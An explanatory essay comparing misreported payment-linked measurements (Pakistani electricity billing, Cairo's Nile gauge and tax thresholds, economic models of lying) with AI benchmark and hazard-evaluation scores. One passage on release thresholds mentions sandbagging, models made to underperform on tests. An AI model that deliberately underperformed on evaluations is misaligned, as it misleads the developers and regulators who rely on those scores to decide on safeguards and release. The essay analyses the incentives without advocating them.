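# Do measurements that set payments get misreported? Nile flood readings and AI evaluation scores

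## What does it mean for a measurement to set a payment?

A payment-linked measurement is one whose result decides, by rule or in practice, who pays, who gets paid or who may act. Households pay for electricity according to a meter reading, and in medieval Cairo the government could lawfully collect the land tax only once the Nile had reached sixteen cubits on a gauge. Anyone who stands to gain or lose by the result has a reason to influence it, and sometimes that person also takes the reading. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has similar arrangements. Companies advertise their models by test scores, and some tests affect whether a company may release a model.

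Governments have long regulated such measurements. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body that harmonises national rules on measuring instruments, explains why in *National metrology systems* (2020). The seller is usually responsible for measuring a product, and the buyer seldom knows much about the process. A 1% error in measuring the natural gas that the world consumes in a year would amount to billions of euros. OIML concludes that parties with conflicting interests in a result need an impartial referee.

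### The parts of a metered bill

An electricity bill involves five things that are easy to confuse. The quantity of interest is the electricity the household used that month. The instrument is the meter. The measurer is the person or body that takes and reports the measurement, here usually the supplier or its meter reader. The report is the usage figure on the bill, and the payment rule is the tariff that turns this figure into money.

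Even the first two can differ without any dishonesty. Measurement scientists call the quantity of interest the measurand, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". A steel rod is slightly longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so anyone who wants its length at 20 °C but measures it in a warm room has measured a different quantity. A formula from physics can correct for the temperature, but other measurements have no such formula.

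Different people can control different parts of the chain, and rules in Great Britain separate some of these roles. The supplier sends the bill, but the meter must match an approved design, carry a seal against tampering and be removed when its certification expires, according to *Electricity meter certification*, from the government's Office for Product Safety and Standards. Manufacturers may certify their own meters if the Office authorises them, and examiners appointed by the Office audit them regularly. A customer who still disputes the readings can ask for an independent test, according to the Office's *Electricity meters*. An examiner checks the meter in the home and again in an approved laboratory. If it runs outside the legal limits, the supplier may have to compensate the customer for over-billing, or agree a payment plan if the meter ran slow. The vast majority of meters that examiners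 tested in 2021 were working correctly. But the test covers only the meter, not whether the supplier records its readings correctly.

Pakistan's electricity regulator, NEPRA, investigated complaints of that kind about bills for July and August 2023. For its *Inquiry Report in the Matter of Excessive Billing by DISCOs* (DISCOs are the distribution companies), NEPRA's staff compared bills with the photographs that meter readers must take of each meter. They checked 6,147 bills from eleven companies, and on 449 the reading differed from the one in the photograph. Of these mismatches, 220 came from a sample of 300 bills at one company, PESCO, while another company had none. Some of the mismatches may have been clerical errors.

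NEPRA nonetheless concluded that the companies had acted deliberately to hide inefficiency. A distribution company loses electricity to theft and poor lines, and every extra unit it bills makes its recorded losses look smaller, whether or not the customer pays. This would explain why one company recovered only 5% of what it charged in "detection bills", the extra charges that companies add for electricity they believe went unbilled. The measurer may therefore care less about the payment than about another judgement based on the same number.

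### How a reported number goes wrong

A reading can change for several reasons once money depends on it. The table uses electricity for all of them.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | The measurer announces a result other than the one the instrument gave | The meter shows 180 units and the company bills 210 |
| Tampering | Someone interferes with the instrument so that it gives a false result | A customer breaks the seal and slows the meter |
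| Gaming | Someone raises or lowers a score without the matching change in the quality it is meant to show | A company reads the meter a week late and treats the figure as one month's use |
| Selective reporting | The measurer takes several true measurements and publishes only the favourable ones | A maker of heaters measures their consumption in ten homes and advertises the lowest three |
| Shading | The measurer uses room for judgement to move the result towards the one preferred | A company must estimate the use behind a broken meter and picks the highest figure it can defend |
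| Proxy drift | The reading comes to imply something different about the thing of interest, though nobody has falsified it | A council infers from meter readings which homes stand empty, until residents install solar panels |
| Real improvement | The quantity of interest changes, and the reading with it | A household insulates its hot-water tank and uses less |

Misreporting, tampering and selective reporting leave different traces. Misreporting leaves two figures that an investigator can compare, as NEPRA's staff did with bills and photographs. Tampering leaves only one figure, which is false, so an investigator has to inspect the meter or install a second one. In selective reporting every published figure is true, and the evidence is in the unpublished measurements.

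Shading is arguably the hardest to establish, because an outsider may not be able to tell an honest estimate from a convenient one. At the end of August 2023, ten of the Pakistani companies listed 492,478 meters as defective, and they charged customers with such meters on an average basis. NEPRA called this a deliberate tactic but added that customers or the treasury might bear the loss, depending on the case.

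The payer usually hopes for real improvement. A price per unit of electricity gives a household a reason to switch things off, and a bonus for exam results is supposed to produce better teaching. So a change in a number after someone attaches money to it is not, by itself, evidence of distortion. To tell improvement from distortion, one generally needs a second measurement of the same quantity that no payment depends on, such as the flow of electricity through the local substation.

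### Proportional and threshold payments

The form of the payment rule affects which readings are worth distorting. Under a proportional rule, the payment is the price per unit, *p*, multiplied by the reading. A measurer who adds *e* units to the reading gains *p* × *e*, whether the household used 50 units or 500.

A threshold payment is a payment or permission that changes all at once when a measurement crosses a set mark. Suppose an amount *B* is due once the reading reaches *T*. Overstating the reading by *e* units then brings in the whole of *B* if the true reading is below *T* by *e* units or less, and nothing otherwise. A tiny distortion near the mark can therefore be worth a great deal. If measurers act on this, reported results pile up just on the profitable side of the mark, which economists call bunching.

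Real tariffs often mix the two forms. Pakistani households that use less than 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month for six months running count as "protected" and pay a lower rate, as the newspaper Dawn explained in its coverage of the inquiry. A billing month may last no more than 30 days. A household that uses 5.5 kWh a day uses 165 kWh in 30 days and 209 kWh in 38 days. An accurate meter, read correctly after 38 days, would therefore put the household over the 200 kWh limit.

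Intervals of this length were common. In July 2023 the company that serves Multan sent 5.7 million household bills based on late meter readings, about 1.5 million of them taken after exactly 38 days. NEPRA found that the delays moved 2.1 million of the company's customers into a higher price band that month and that about 647,000 lost their protected status. The Power Division, the government department responsible for electricity, disputed the inquiry's data and methods, noting that NEPRA's own statistics showed about 76% of customers receiving their bills on time in July and 81% in August. The intervals also don't establish motive, because a company short of meter readers would take late readings too, and the same households would cross the same mark.

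### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two maxims from the 1970s dominate discussion of these problems. The first is Goodhart's law, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, proposed it at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, lists his *Problems of Monetary Management* as the law's first appearance.

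Goodhart was thinking of the link between the quantity of money and national income. Around 1970 the Bank's economists found that this link was stable in Britain, and in 1971 the Bank dropped its direct limits on lending, partly because of that finding. Banks began to compete for deposits by offering higher interest. Within a couple of years the link had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, though it held for a narrower measure. Critics blamed lax policy, while Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the new competition between banks. Either way, it did not depend on anyone falsifying a figure, so it was a case of proxy drift, as described above. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a retrospective published on a blog, he calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a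 good measure", is by Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in 1997; FORRT's research-methods glossary gives the reference.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about government statistics in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), which he had drafted some years earlier. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that the indicator also becomes more likely to damage the activity that it is supposed to track. The second claim goes further than Goodhart, since it concerns damage to the activity as well as to the number. In one of his cases, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, private contractors earned their fees by raising pupils' test scores, and they taught the answers to questions from the final test. Another case is the police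 "clearance rate", the share of crimes that the police solve. Burglars who confessed to many old burglaries improved the rate and could get lighter sentences in return, and some probably confessed to burglaries they had not committed.

Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. In one example, Chicago had elaborate safeguards for counting votes and very few for the census, yet people in the region trusted the census and suspected the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and power had always depended on the vote counts, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census.

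Both laws are warnings, and they leave out most of what a prediction would need, including who will manipulate the number. In Texarkana the contractors did, but Goodhart notes in his retrospective that the authority that sets a target often wants to announce a success, and may therefore tolerate manipulation by those it supervises.

Misreporting can also go in either direction. Police forces under pressure have pushed clearance rates up and recorded crime down. Campbell reports rumours that staff on some remedial teaching programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that the final test would show a larger gain. If so, the same staff had reason to lower scores on the first test and raise them on the final one.

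Campbell's phrase "the more … the more" means that distortion increases as a measurement is used more for decisions, but it doesn't specify by how much. Campbell himself named the census and the cost-of-living index as relatively immune to distortion. Estimating the size of the effect requires knowing what the measurer gains, what the distortion costs and how likely someone is to notice, which are factors that formal models address.

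### How AI models are tested

The standard tool for comparing AI models is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, that the word comes from land surveying, where it meant a mark cut into a surface as a reference point for heights. The makers of a typical benchmark assemble questions or problems that are separate from the models' training material and pair each with the desired answer. Whoever runs the test gives every task to the model and compares its outputs with the desired answers. A metric, such as the percentage correct, turns the comparison into one score.

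Researchers at universities and companies write most benchmarks, but anyone with access to a model can run them. Developers run them throughout development because they are cheap and quick. When developers release a model, they publish its scores, so the company selling the model is also the one measuring it. Good scores matter to developers. Eriksson and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

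A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, either by benchmark score or by users' votes. To vote, a user typically puts a question to two unnamed models and picks the better answer, and the operator turns many such choices into a ranking. Universities, specialist companies and non-profit groups run leaderboards. Some operators test the models themselves, and others accept results that developers send in. There is usually no written rule linking payment to the ranking, so customers and investors look at it and decide for themselves.

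All these tests measure something poorly defined compared with what an electricity meter measures. "Reasoning ability" has no exact definition, as a kilowatt-hour does, and a benchmark contains only a sample of tasks that its makers take to represent it. A model that has met the test questions during training can therefore score well without having the ability, much as the pupils in Texarkana could, and there is no way to correct its score as one can correct for temperature when using a steel rod.

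Hazard evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They may be exam-style questions, practical tasks for the model, or trials in which people attempt a task with and without its help. The developer's own staff usually run them before release, sometimes alongside outside contractors or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

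Developers and governments compare the results with release thresholds, the levels of measured capability or risk at which they require safeguards or withhold release. Developers set many of these thresholds in their own safety policies and usually judge for themselves whether a model has reached them. Legislators have begun to set others. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

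A release threshold works like a threshold payment, except that the reward is permission instead of money. A developer that wants to release its model benefits from scoring below the threshold, whereas on a leaderboard the same company wants the highest score it can get. Eriksson and colleagues point to research showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging.

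## Did Nile readings set taxes, and were they falsified?

For thousands of years the Nile flooded the fields of Egypt every summer and drained away in time for sowing. The moisture it left in the soil was the only water a crop received before the harvest in March, so the height of the flood gave Egyptians an early idea of how much grain they would have and how much tax their rulers could collect. The great dam at Aswan, built between 1960 and 1970, brought the flood under control (Klinger 2024, *πάντα ῥεῖ*). Until then people measured it with gauges called nilometers. Egypt Today's *Measuring the Nile* distinguishes three kinds: a column standing in the water, a well connected to the river by a channel, and a flight of steps in the bank.

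The Cairo gauge is a column inside a well on Roda, an island in the Nile. It was connected with taxation from the beginning, because the official who ordered the first gauge there in 715 was in charge of collecting Egypt's land tax. A flood destroyed that gauge, and the caliph al-Mutawakkil rebuilt it in 861, according to world4.eu's *The Nilometer on the Isle of Rhoda, Cairo, rebuilt in 861*.

*Nilometer*, an article in the 1797 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, reprints a detailed description of the gauge by James Bruce, a Scottish traveller who visited Cairo in the late 1760s. River water enters a marble-lined well through a large opening, and a thin eight-sided column rises from the bottom. Bruce counted twenty cubits on the column, each 22 inches long. The lowest two were blank, to allow for sludge, and each of the others was divided into 24 digits. French engineers who measured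 the column in 1800 found sixteen cubits of about 54 centimetres, so a digit was a little over two centimetres.

Under the Fatimids, who ruled Egypt from 969 to 1171, the keeper of the gauge reported to the caliph every day for the forty days or so of the river's rise, according to *The Nile*, a study of how the river affected the dynasty. By the 1830s the public received daily figures too. The English scholar Edward Lane, in *An Account of the Manners and Customs of the Modern Egyptians*, describes criers who walked the streets of Cairo from early July and called out how many digits the river had risen. Lane put little trust in these figures because the people at the gauge generally told the criers nothing or gave them false information.

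The most important reading was sixteen cubits, the threshold the Nile had to reach before the land tax was due. Lane calls this condition an old law, and *The Nile* describes a similar rule for the Fatimid period. The number is older than the gauge, since coins struck at Alexandria in the late first century already show the Nile with the figure sixteen. When the river reached the mark, the criers went round with boys carrying flags, and workmen cut the earth dam that closed Cairo's canal. When it fell short, people prayed and fasted instead of holding the festival.

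### Did the height of the water set the rate?

Popular accounts often go further and claim that officials could read the tax off the gauge. National Geographic (2016), for example, describes an ancient gauge under the heading "Water Gauge and Tax Table". The idea goes back at least to the Greek geographer Strabo, who saw the gauge at Elephantine in southern Egypt and wrote that it mattered to officials because "the higher the rise of the water, the higher are the taxes" (as translated in *Egypt Through The Stereoscope*).

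Strabo's sentence fits two arrangements. Officials may have charged more per field after a high flood, or they may have charged the same per field and collected more in total because the water reached more fields. In the second case, officials could forecast revenue from a reading, but somebody still had to find out whose land the water had covered.

Bruce thought that Egypt had once measured the land and then stopped. According to the Britannica, farmers in antiquity owed a share of their crop, which officials calculated from the height of the water and a survey of the land it had covered. The Arab and later the Turkish government taxed people "by the elevation alone of the water". A farmer whose fields stayed dry in a good year would then have owed tax on a harvest he never had. The article says the tax was sometimes "cruelly oppressive".

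The text of Luigi Mayer's *Views in Egypt* (1801), which world4.eu reproduces, contradicts this. There the sixteen-cubit mark decides only whether the tribute is due at all. Once it is due, officials measure the land. A tenant pays the full tax on land that the river covered, half on land that he watered with machines, to compensate him for the extra labour, and nothing on land that stayed dry. With *F* acres flooded, *M* acres watered by machine and a full rate of *r* per acre, the rule is:

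- tax = 0, if the river peaks below sixteen cubits
- tax = *r* × (*F* + *M*/2), if it peaks at sixteen or more

A tenant with six flooded acres, two acres watered by machine and two dry acres would pay for seven acres, whether the river peaked at sixteen and a half cubits or at eighteen. The book copies its description of the column almost word for word from Bruce, so its agreement with him about the marble and the markings adds little evidence, but its information about the tax evidently came from elsewhere.

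Evidence from earlier periods favours Mayer's version. Under the Fatimids, an agent surveyed the land after the water receded and noted how much farmers could cultivate. Where the flood was insufficient, the ruler did not charge the tax. At harvest, officials went out again to fix the share of the crop due. *The Nile* explains that a fixed tax would have charged the victims of a low river as much as everybody else. Bruce's statement about Arab governments was therefore wrong for at least one of them.

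Papyri from Roman Egypt support the same conclusion. In February 202 a landholder near the village of Karanis declared that two arouras of private land, about half a hectare, had received no water that year. About ten such declarations survive for the flood of 163. Officials also kept registers of flooded land and sent out inspectors. If the height of the river had fixed everyone's tax, nobody would have needed to report dry land plot by plot. One papyrus from 170 lists land that had stayed dry every year since 164, although the flood of 164 was excellent in that district. Either the water could not reach this land or the holder was lying, and it would have been impossible to tell which from a gauge reading.

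But Bruce may not have invented his rule. Mayer's text includes a further mark at twenty cubits. When the water reached it, criers proclaimed that the flood would fertilise the whole country, and all of it became liable for tax. In such a year the height alone decided the tax, and Bruce may have mistaken this special case for the general rule. The height could also have set a district's total tax, with a survey used to divide it among the farmers. The historian Richard Cooper, writing about the Middle Ages, says that the flood's height determined how much tax the government assigned to each district.

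There is little evidence that the pharaohs used Nile readings to set taxes, or for the tax tables that popular accounts confidently present for this period. Egyptians recorded the river's annual peak as early as the third millennium BCE. But in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions*, Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2017) rely on Cooper's description of medieval Egypt for the use of such readings in taxation, and "conjecture" that the same was true in antiquity. They also cite evidence of an inspection journey along the river in 1140 BCE, which suggests that the pharaohs' officials inspected farms as well as the water level.

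### Who wanted a high reading, and who wanted a low one

The tax gave the government a reason to want a reading of sixteen cubits, but the keeper of the gauge had his own reasons to want a higher one. Fatimid caliphs rewarded him with mounts, robes of honour and extra titles in years when he could announce about eighteen cubits, and one eleventh-century visitor put his annual pay at 1,000 dinars. His title, Ibn Abi'l-Raddad, was still in use in some form eight centuries later. In a crier's song that Lane wrote down in the 1830s, "Aboo-Raddád" is entitled to a gold coin from the government for every digit that the river rises. The coin was worth about a third of a pound sterling or rather less, so an extra cubit of 24 digits would have earned him up to eight pounds. The song is weak evidence of what the treasury paid, but payment by the digit, unlike the land tax, would have rewarded exaggeration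 at any height.

Grain dealers could profit from the opposite error, because stored wheat gained value when people expected a poor harvest. In 1024 a court dignitary ordered a wall around the gauge, and the keeper complained that it obstructed the water and made the readings inaccurate. Poor construction may explain the fault, but the historian Thierry Bianquis, whom *The Nile* cites, suspects that it was deliberate and part of a scheme to raise the price of wheat. If so, the wall was a form of tampering, and the keeper could have announced a false figure in good faith. However, the accusation comes from the keeper, who was the dignitary's rival.

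The government also withheld readings from the public to prevent hoarding. Before the Fatimids came, early reports of a low river used to cause panic. People stored food, prices rose, and the hoarding itself led to shortages. The caliph al-Mu'izz, who moved to Egypt in 973, therefore banned public announcements until the river reached sixteen cubits. Until then, only he and his general were to receive the figures. This was selective reporting, though people could presumably still infer from a late announcement that the river was low. The Fatimid caliphs also had a financial interest in the food supply, because they were wholesalers of wheat themselves.

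### Lane's accusation

Lane makes the most direct accusation of misreporting. He writes that the people of Cairo are "always deceived" about the sixteen cubits, because the government wants them to believe as early as possible that the river has reached that level. It proclaimed this level between about 6 and 16 August, when the water near Cairo had risen 20 or 21 feet. A moderately good flood rose another three or four feet after that, and the river did not peak until late September.

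Lane was well placed to hear about such things, since he spoke Arabic, lived among Egyptians in Cairo and spent the night before the 1834 ceremony on the river and on Roda, where he could watch the preparations. But he watched the dam, not the column, he doesn't name anyone who told him of the deception, and he was elsewhere for many of the years his "always" covers. A popular illustrated book of the 1880s also claims that officials announced the mark early so that peasants would start paying. Its account of the crier follows Lane's so closely, down to the blessings on the household, that the book may well have drawn on him.

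Lane's figures do not prove the charge either, because he gives the rise in feet from low water and does not report the starting level. The law concerned cubits on the column, which stood in several cubits of water even when the river was at its lowest. Bruce put this starting level at five cubits. A rise of 20 to 21 feet equals 11.3 to 11.8 of the cubits that the French engineers measured, so from five cubits the water would have reached 16.3 to 16.8, and the proclamation would have been true. If the river started from three cubits in Lane's time, the same rise would have reached only 14.3 to 14.8, and the proclamation would have overstated the level by more than a cubit.

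Other observations give Lane some support. Mid-nineteenth-century measurements put the average rise at Roda at 24 feet, which agrees with his total, but the river had risen only two-thirds of that, 16 feet or about nine cubits, by the middle of August. Starting from five cubits, the water would have stood near fourteen when Cairo had already celebrated sixteen. These are averages, and the river rose much faster in some years than in others, so they make it likely that the announcement was habitually premature but don't prove that it was in any particular August.

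Even if the announcement was early, tax need not have been the only motive. The dam across the canal rose 22 or 23 feet above the lowest level of the Nile. If the government had waited for the last few feet of the flood, the water would have run over the dam before anyone cut it, and people would have taken that as an evil omen. In 1834 the river rose so quickly that workmen cut the dam on 5 August for fear of this. The announcement also discouraged hoarders, so even a government that cared only about the price of bread would have had a reason to make it early. On the day of the proclamation, the criers sang that "the hoarder [of grain] has failed" and wished blindness on him if he still hoped for scarcity.

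One part of the ceremony resembles a safeguard. The kadi, or judge, attended the cutting of the dam and wrote a document attesting that the river had risen high enough. Egypt was part of the Ottoman Empire, and the document was rushed to the capital, Constantinople. This constrained officials in Cairo to some extent, because they owed the sultan a tribute out of the revenue and could not easily announce sixteen cubits to the peasants while telling him that the flood had failed. But Lane does not mention the judge visiting the gauge. The officials could also cite other figures to justify not paying. For some time before the French invasion of 1798, they reported that the expenses of collection had absorbed the whole tribute.

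If the river later passed sixteen cubits, as it usually did, the peasants owed the tax anyway and an early announcement only gained the government a few weeks. If the river stopped at fifteen and a half, a false announcement would have created a tax that the law did not allow, though Lane gives no example of this.

### What the flood records can show

Historians can test the suspicion against a long series of readings. *The Cairo Nilometer* (Popper, 1951) studies records of the river's rise from 641 to 1890. The official registers are mostly lost. The main source for the years up to 1470 is Ibn Taghri Birdi, a fifteenth-century chronicler of Egypt, so most of those figures are later copies. According to *The Nile*, figures from several fourteenth- and fifteenth-century chroniclers match well enough for historians to reconstruct an almost complete and "fairly accurate" register.

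Agreement among the chroniclers shows that they copied carefully from common or related records. It doesn't show that the keeper's original entry was true, because they would have copied a false figure just as carefully. The low readings are better evidence of honesty. The chroniclers record that the river peaked at 12 cubits and 21 digits in 1200, which led to famine, so keepers did not report sixteen cubits every year. But nobody could have hidden such a poor flood, and keepers would have been most tempted to lie when the water stopped a few digits short of sixteen cubits.

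A historian could test whether keepers reported failed floods as adequate by looking for bunching just above sixteen cubits in Popper's series. This would not test Lane's accusation, which concerns the date of the announcement. If the government proclaimed sixteen cubits too early, in early August, and the river reached eighteen in September, a table of yearly peaks would correctly show eighteen and would not reveal that the August announcement was false.

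### When twenty cubits left the fields dry

A reading can mislead even when everyone reports it honestly. By law, sixteen cubits on the column counted as enough water on the land, but this became less accurate over the centuries. Each year, some of the silt that the Nile carries from Ethiopia settles on the river bed. Borsch (2000), in *Nile Floods and the Irrigation System in Fifteenth-Century Egypt*, estimates that the bed rose about 10 centimetres a century. The river's lowest and highest levels rose with it, and silt also built up on the fields, but the marks on the column stayed in place.

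Silt alone would have shifted the scale by one cubit in about five hundred years, but in the fifteenth century it shifted faster. Earlier observers had considered about 17 cubits ideal, 14 or 15 too low, and 19 or 20 dangerous because so much water would ruin the harvest. The chronicler al-Maqrizi recorded that people used to pray for the river to stay below twenty cubits, but he complained that in his own day floods of nearly twenty did not even water the land.

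Borsch attributes the change to the decay of the irrigation system. Farmers in Upper Egypt, the long valley south of Cairo, used canals to lead the flood into large basins and dikes to hold it there. They had to dredge the canals and repair the dikes constantly. After the Black Death reached Egypt in 1347, repeated plagues killed much of the labour force, and nomadic herders moved on to land that farmers could no longer maintain. Water that would once have filled the basins and soaked into the fields ran down to Cairo instead, raising the level at the gauge.

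The size of the effect follows from a short calculation:

1. Between 1355 and 1502 the September peak rose by 88 centimetres. Ordinary silting accounts for about 15 of them, which leaves 73.
2. By a nineteenth-century engineer's figures, the top metre on a Cairo gauge corresponds to a flow of 2,200 cubic metres a second. The unexplained 73 centimetres therefore correspond to about 1,600.
3. If all the basins of Upper Egypt were working, they would cover about 8.4 billion square metres to a depth of one metre. Filling them over forty days takes about 2,430 cubic metres a second.
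4. Dividing 1,600 by 2,430 gives roughly two-thirds, the share of the basins that had stopped taking in water.

Borsch treats this as an indication of scale and concludes that probably half or more of the basins had failed. The estimate applies nineteenth-century flow measurements to the river as it was four hundred years earlier, and it uses the peaks in Popper's tables, so any errors the keepers made would affect it too. Borsch rules out some rival explanations. Heavier monsoon rains should have left accounts of unusual rainfall in Yemen, East Africa or India, and there are none. A shift in the river's course near the gauge should have affected the low-water readings in June, yet these rose at about their usual pace.

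Misreporting is another possible explanation, though it fits only part of the evidence. If keepers had started to exaggerate the September peak, their figures would have risen while the fields stayed dry, and the June readings, which did not affect taxes, would have remained normal. But a government that wanted its tax needed sixteen cubits and gained nothing from twenty, unless it could invoke a rule like the one Mayer describes for that height. A keeper whom the treasury paid by the digit might have gained. The strongest evidence against exaggeration is that chroniclers of the 1420s and 1430s repeatedly noted that the flood receded too quickly. Misreading a column could not have caused this, but one would expect it if fewer basins held the water back and released it slowly.

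This is proxy drift, and it could also go the other way, with the same reading coming to indicate a better harvest. Strabo, quoted in Ancient Origins' *Nilometers*, wrote that the best harvests once required fourteen cubits and that eight meant famine. Under Petronius, the Roman governor in the 20s BCE, twelve cubits gave the largest crop, and nobody went hungry in a year of only eight. Better canal upkeep would account for the difference.

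Because the legal mark stayed at sixteen cubits as the riverbed rose, the river reached it earlier in the season and in poorer years, so the government could collect the tax more often without falsifying anything. This may be part of what Lane saw. Sixteen cubits in 1834 was arguably worth no more to a farmer than fifteen had been in the early fourteenth century, a level that observers then would have called too low. The proclamation could therefore have given the column's reading accurately and still misled people about the harvest. Correcting the mark would have reduced the government's revenue, and Lane describes the law as old.

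### What the gauge told the state about farmers

Despite these faults, the gauge let the government judge the harvest without relying on the people it taxed. A farmer who delivers little grain may have had a bad year, been idle, or hidden some of the crop, and an official far away cannot easily tell which. Mayshar and colleagues argue that officials in Egypt could tell, because conditions in any one year were much the same across an irrigation basin and fairly similar between basins. They see this as one reason Egypt had a strong central state early on and its peasants did not own their land.

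In their model, a harvest is large only if the farmer works hard and growing conditions are good. Conditions are good with probability *p*. The ruler sees the harvest but not the work, and also sees a signal, such as the height of the flood. The signal correctly indicates growing conditions with probability *q*, which ranges from one half (useless) to one (perfect). The ruler can reward large harvests with a bonus and dismiss a tenant whose harvest is small despite a good signal. A hard-working tenant then loses the land by mistake with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*).

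Suppose that one flood in five fails, roughly National Geographic's estimate for pharaonic times, so that *p* is 0.8. A ruler whose signal is right 60% of the time would wrongly dismiss 8% of hard-working tenants each year, compared with 2% if the signal were right 90% of the time. The ruler has to find and train replacements for dismissed tenants, so the threat of dismissal is less of a burden to the ruler when the signal is accurate. The ruler can then offer smaller bonuses and keep more of the grain. Mayshar and colleagues get similar results when the farmer hides part of the crop instead of working less, and when a provincial governor collects a good harvest but reports a bad one to the king.

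The evidence for so clear a signal is mixed. Roman officials had to deal with dry plots even in years of excellent floods, and the Fatimids still sent surveyors into the fields, which would have been a waste of money if the gauge reading had been enough. But the reading could still expose a large lie, such as a whole district pleading drought when the column had shown eighteen cubits. Insurers now use rain gauges in much the same way, paying farmers based on rainfall instead of the farmers' own reports of their crops.

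But the model assumes that ruler and farmer both see the signal and that neither can alter it. In Cairo, the government employed the keeper, controlled access to his figures and decided when to publish them. The gauge therefore gave farmers much less opportunity to misreport, but the state could still do so. If the ruler in the example above announced a good flood every year, regardless of the actual level, hard-working tenants would be blamed for every failed harvest, and the rate of wrongful dismissal would rise from 2% to 20%.

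Mayshar and colleagues argue that a ruler who deals with many tenants year after year might keep the bargain, because breaking it even once would stop tenants believing in the bonuses and threats. This restrains a ruler only if tenants can recognise a breach. Egyptian farmers could to some extent, because each saw how far the water came up his own fields. But the law referred to the column on Roda, which a farmer in Upper Egypt could not check.

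## When does it pay to distort a measurement?

Economists work out the size of a distortion by comparing what the measurer gains from a false report with what the measurer loses by it. The measurer stops when distorting the figure any further would bring more loss than gain.

### A payment for every unit

Suppose the measurer sees the true value *t*, reports *r*, and earns *p* for each unit reported. A false report costs the measurer (*c*/2)(*r* − *t*)², where *c* is large if lying is difficult or dangerous and small if it is easy. The measurer's payoff is:

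- payoff = *p* × *r* − (*c*/2)(*r* − *t*)²

Because the formula squares the gap between report and truth, the first small lie costs almost nothing and each further step costs more than the last. A further step always brings in *p* per unit, while its cost per unit is *c* × (*r* − *t*). The measurer stops where the two are equal, so the best report is:

- *r* = *t* + *p*/*c*

If a keeper of the Cairo gauge earns one gold coin for each cubit he announces, and *c* is 2, he adds half a cubit to every flood, whether the river stands at 13 cubits or 18. The lie earns him half a coin and costs him a quarter of a coin, leaving a profit of a quarter. If the reward rises to two coins per cubit, he adds a whole cubit, and his profit from lying quadruples to one coin. If the reward stays at one coin but lying becomes twice as costly, he adds only a quarter of a cubit.

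Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, mentions several forms the cost can take: penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying (a manager may have to spend time "cooking the numbers") and the aversion to lying that people show in experiments. *c* is higher for a clerk who would have to break a seal and forge a photograph than for one who only has to estimate usage because the meter is broken.

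### What the payer can subtract

A payer who knows *p* and *c* can undo the lie by subtracting *p*/*c* from the announced level. When the keeper announces 16.5 cubits, the payer subtracts half a cubit and correctly concludes that the river stands at 16. The keeper has lied without deceiving anyone. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) allows for this by defining lying and deception separately.

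The keeper still has to exaggerate to be believed, because if he honestly announced 16, the payer would take off half a cubit and conclude 15.5. Kartik calls this language inflation. The keeper ends up with the pay that an honest man would get from a trusting payer, less the quarter of a coin that the lie costs him. He would be better off if somebody locked the gauge and everyone knew it. Kartik's example is the stock analyst whose firm also underwrites a company's shares. Such analysts tend to recommend the shares too warmly, and clients who know about the connection can discount the advice.

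The correction fails near the end of a scale. If a score cannot exceed 100 and measurers add five points, they report 100 for every true score of 95 or more, and the reader cannot tell a 95 from a 99 by subtracting. Kartik finds a similar pattern when the reader adjusts for everything the reader could know. The reader can still work out low values from the inflated reports, but high values are reported together at the top of the scale. This group shrinks as measurers stand to lose more by lying, and when they stand to lose a great deal, their reports are close to the truth.

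### When the payer can't tell who exaggerates more

Subtraction also requires every measurer to have the same *c*, or the payer to know each measurer's *c*. If the reward is one coin per cubit, a cautious keeper with a *c* of 4 adds a quarter of a cubit, while a bold keeper with a *c* of 1 adds a whole cubit. A payer who hears 16.5 without knowing which keeper reported it can't tell whether the river is at 16.25 or 15.5. The best available correction is to subtract the average exaggeration, 0.625, which leaves an error of 0.375 cubits in either direction. The keepers' reports can also rank two rivers in the wrong order, since the bold keeper reports a river at 15.5 as 16.5 and the cautious keeper reports a river at 16 as 16.25.

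Doubling the reward doubles both exaggerations, and the error with them, to 0.75 cubits. If a keeper's boldness has nothing to do with how high his river is, a simple formula gives the share of the variation in reports that reflects real differences:

- share = *V* / (*V* + *p*² × *G*)

Here *V* is the variance, or spread, of the true values, and *G* is the variance of 1/*c* among the measurers. If both equal 1, the share of the variation that is real is 100% at a stake of 0, 50% at a stake of 1 and 20% at a stake of 2. If *G* is zero, because everyone finds lying equally hard, the share is 100% at any stake.

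*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) distinguishes a person's "natural action", what they would do if nobody were judging, from their "gaming ability", how easily they can push the action higher. As the stakes rise, an observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. When a lot depends on a credit score, it may therefore reveal who knows how to improve a credit score. Frankel and Kartik also point out that showing the same actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the existing observers.

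A payer can respond by relying less on the number. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), by the same two economists, considers a search engine that ranks websites by a statistic their owners can manipulate. Before anyone games the ranking, the engine would give the statistic a weight of 1. Owners then start gaming it, which makes the statistic less reliable, so the engine lowers the weight. In the paper's worked example, the weight settles at 0.68, which is the best weight given the amount of gaming that occurs at 0.68.

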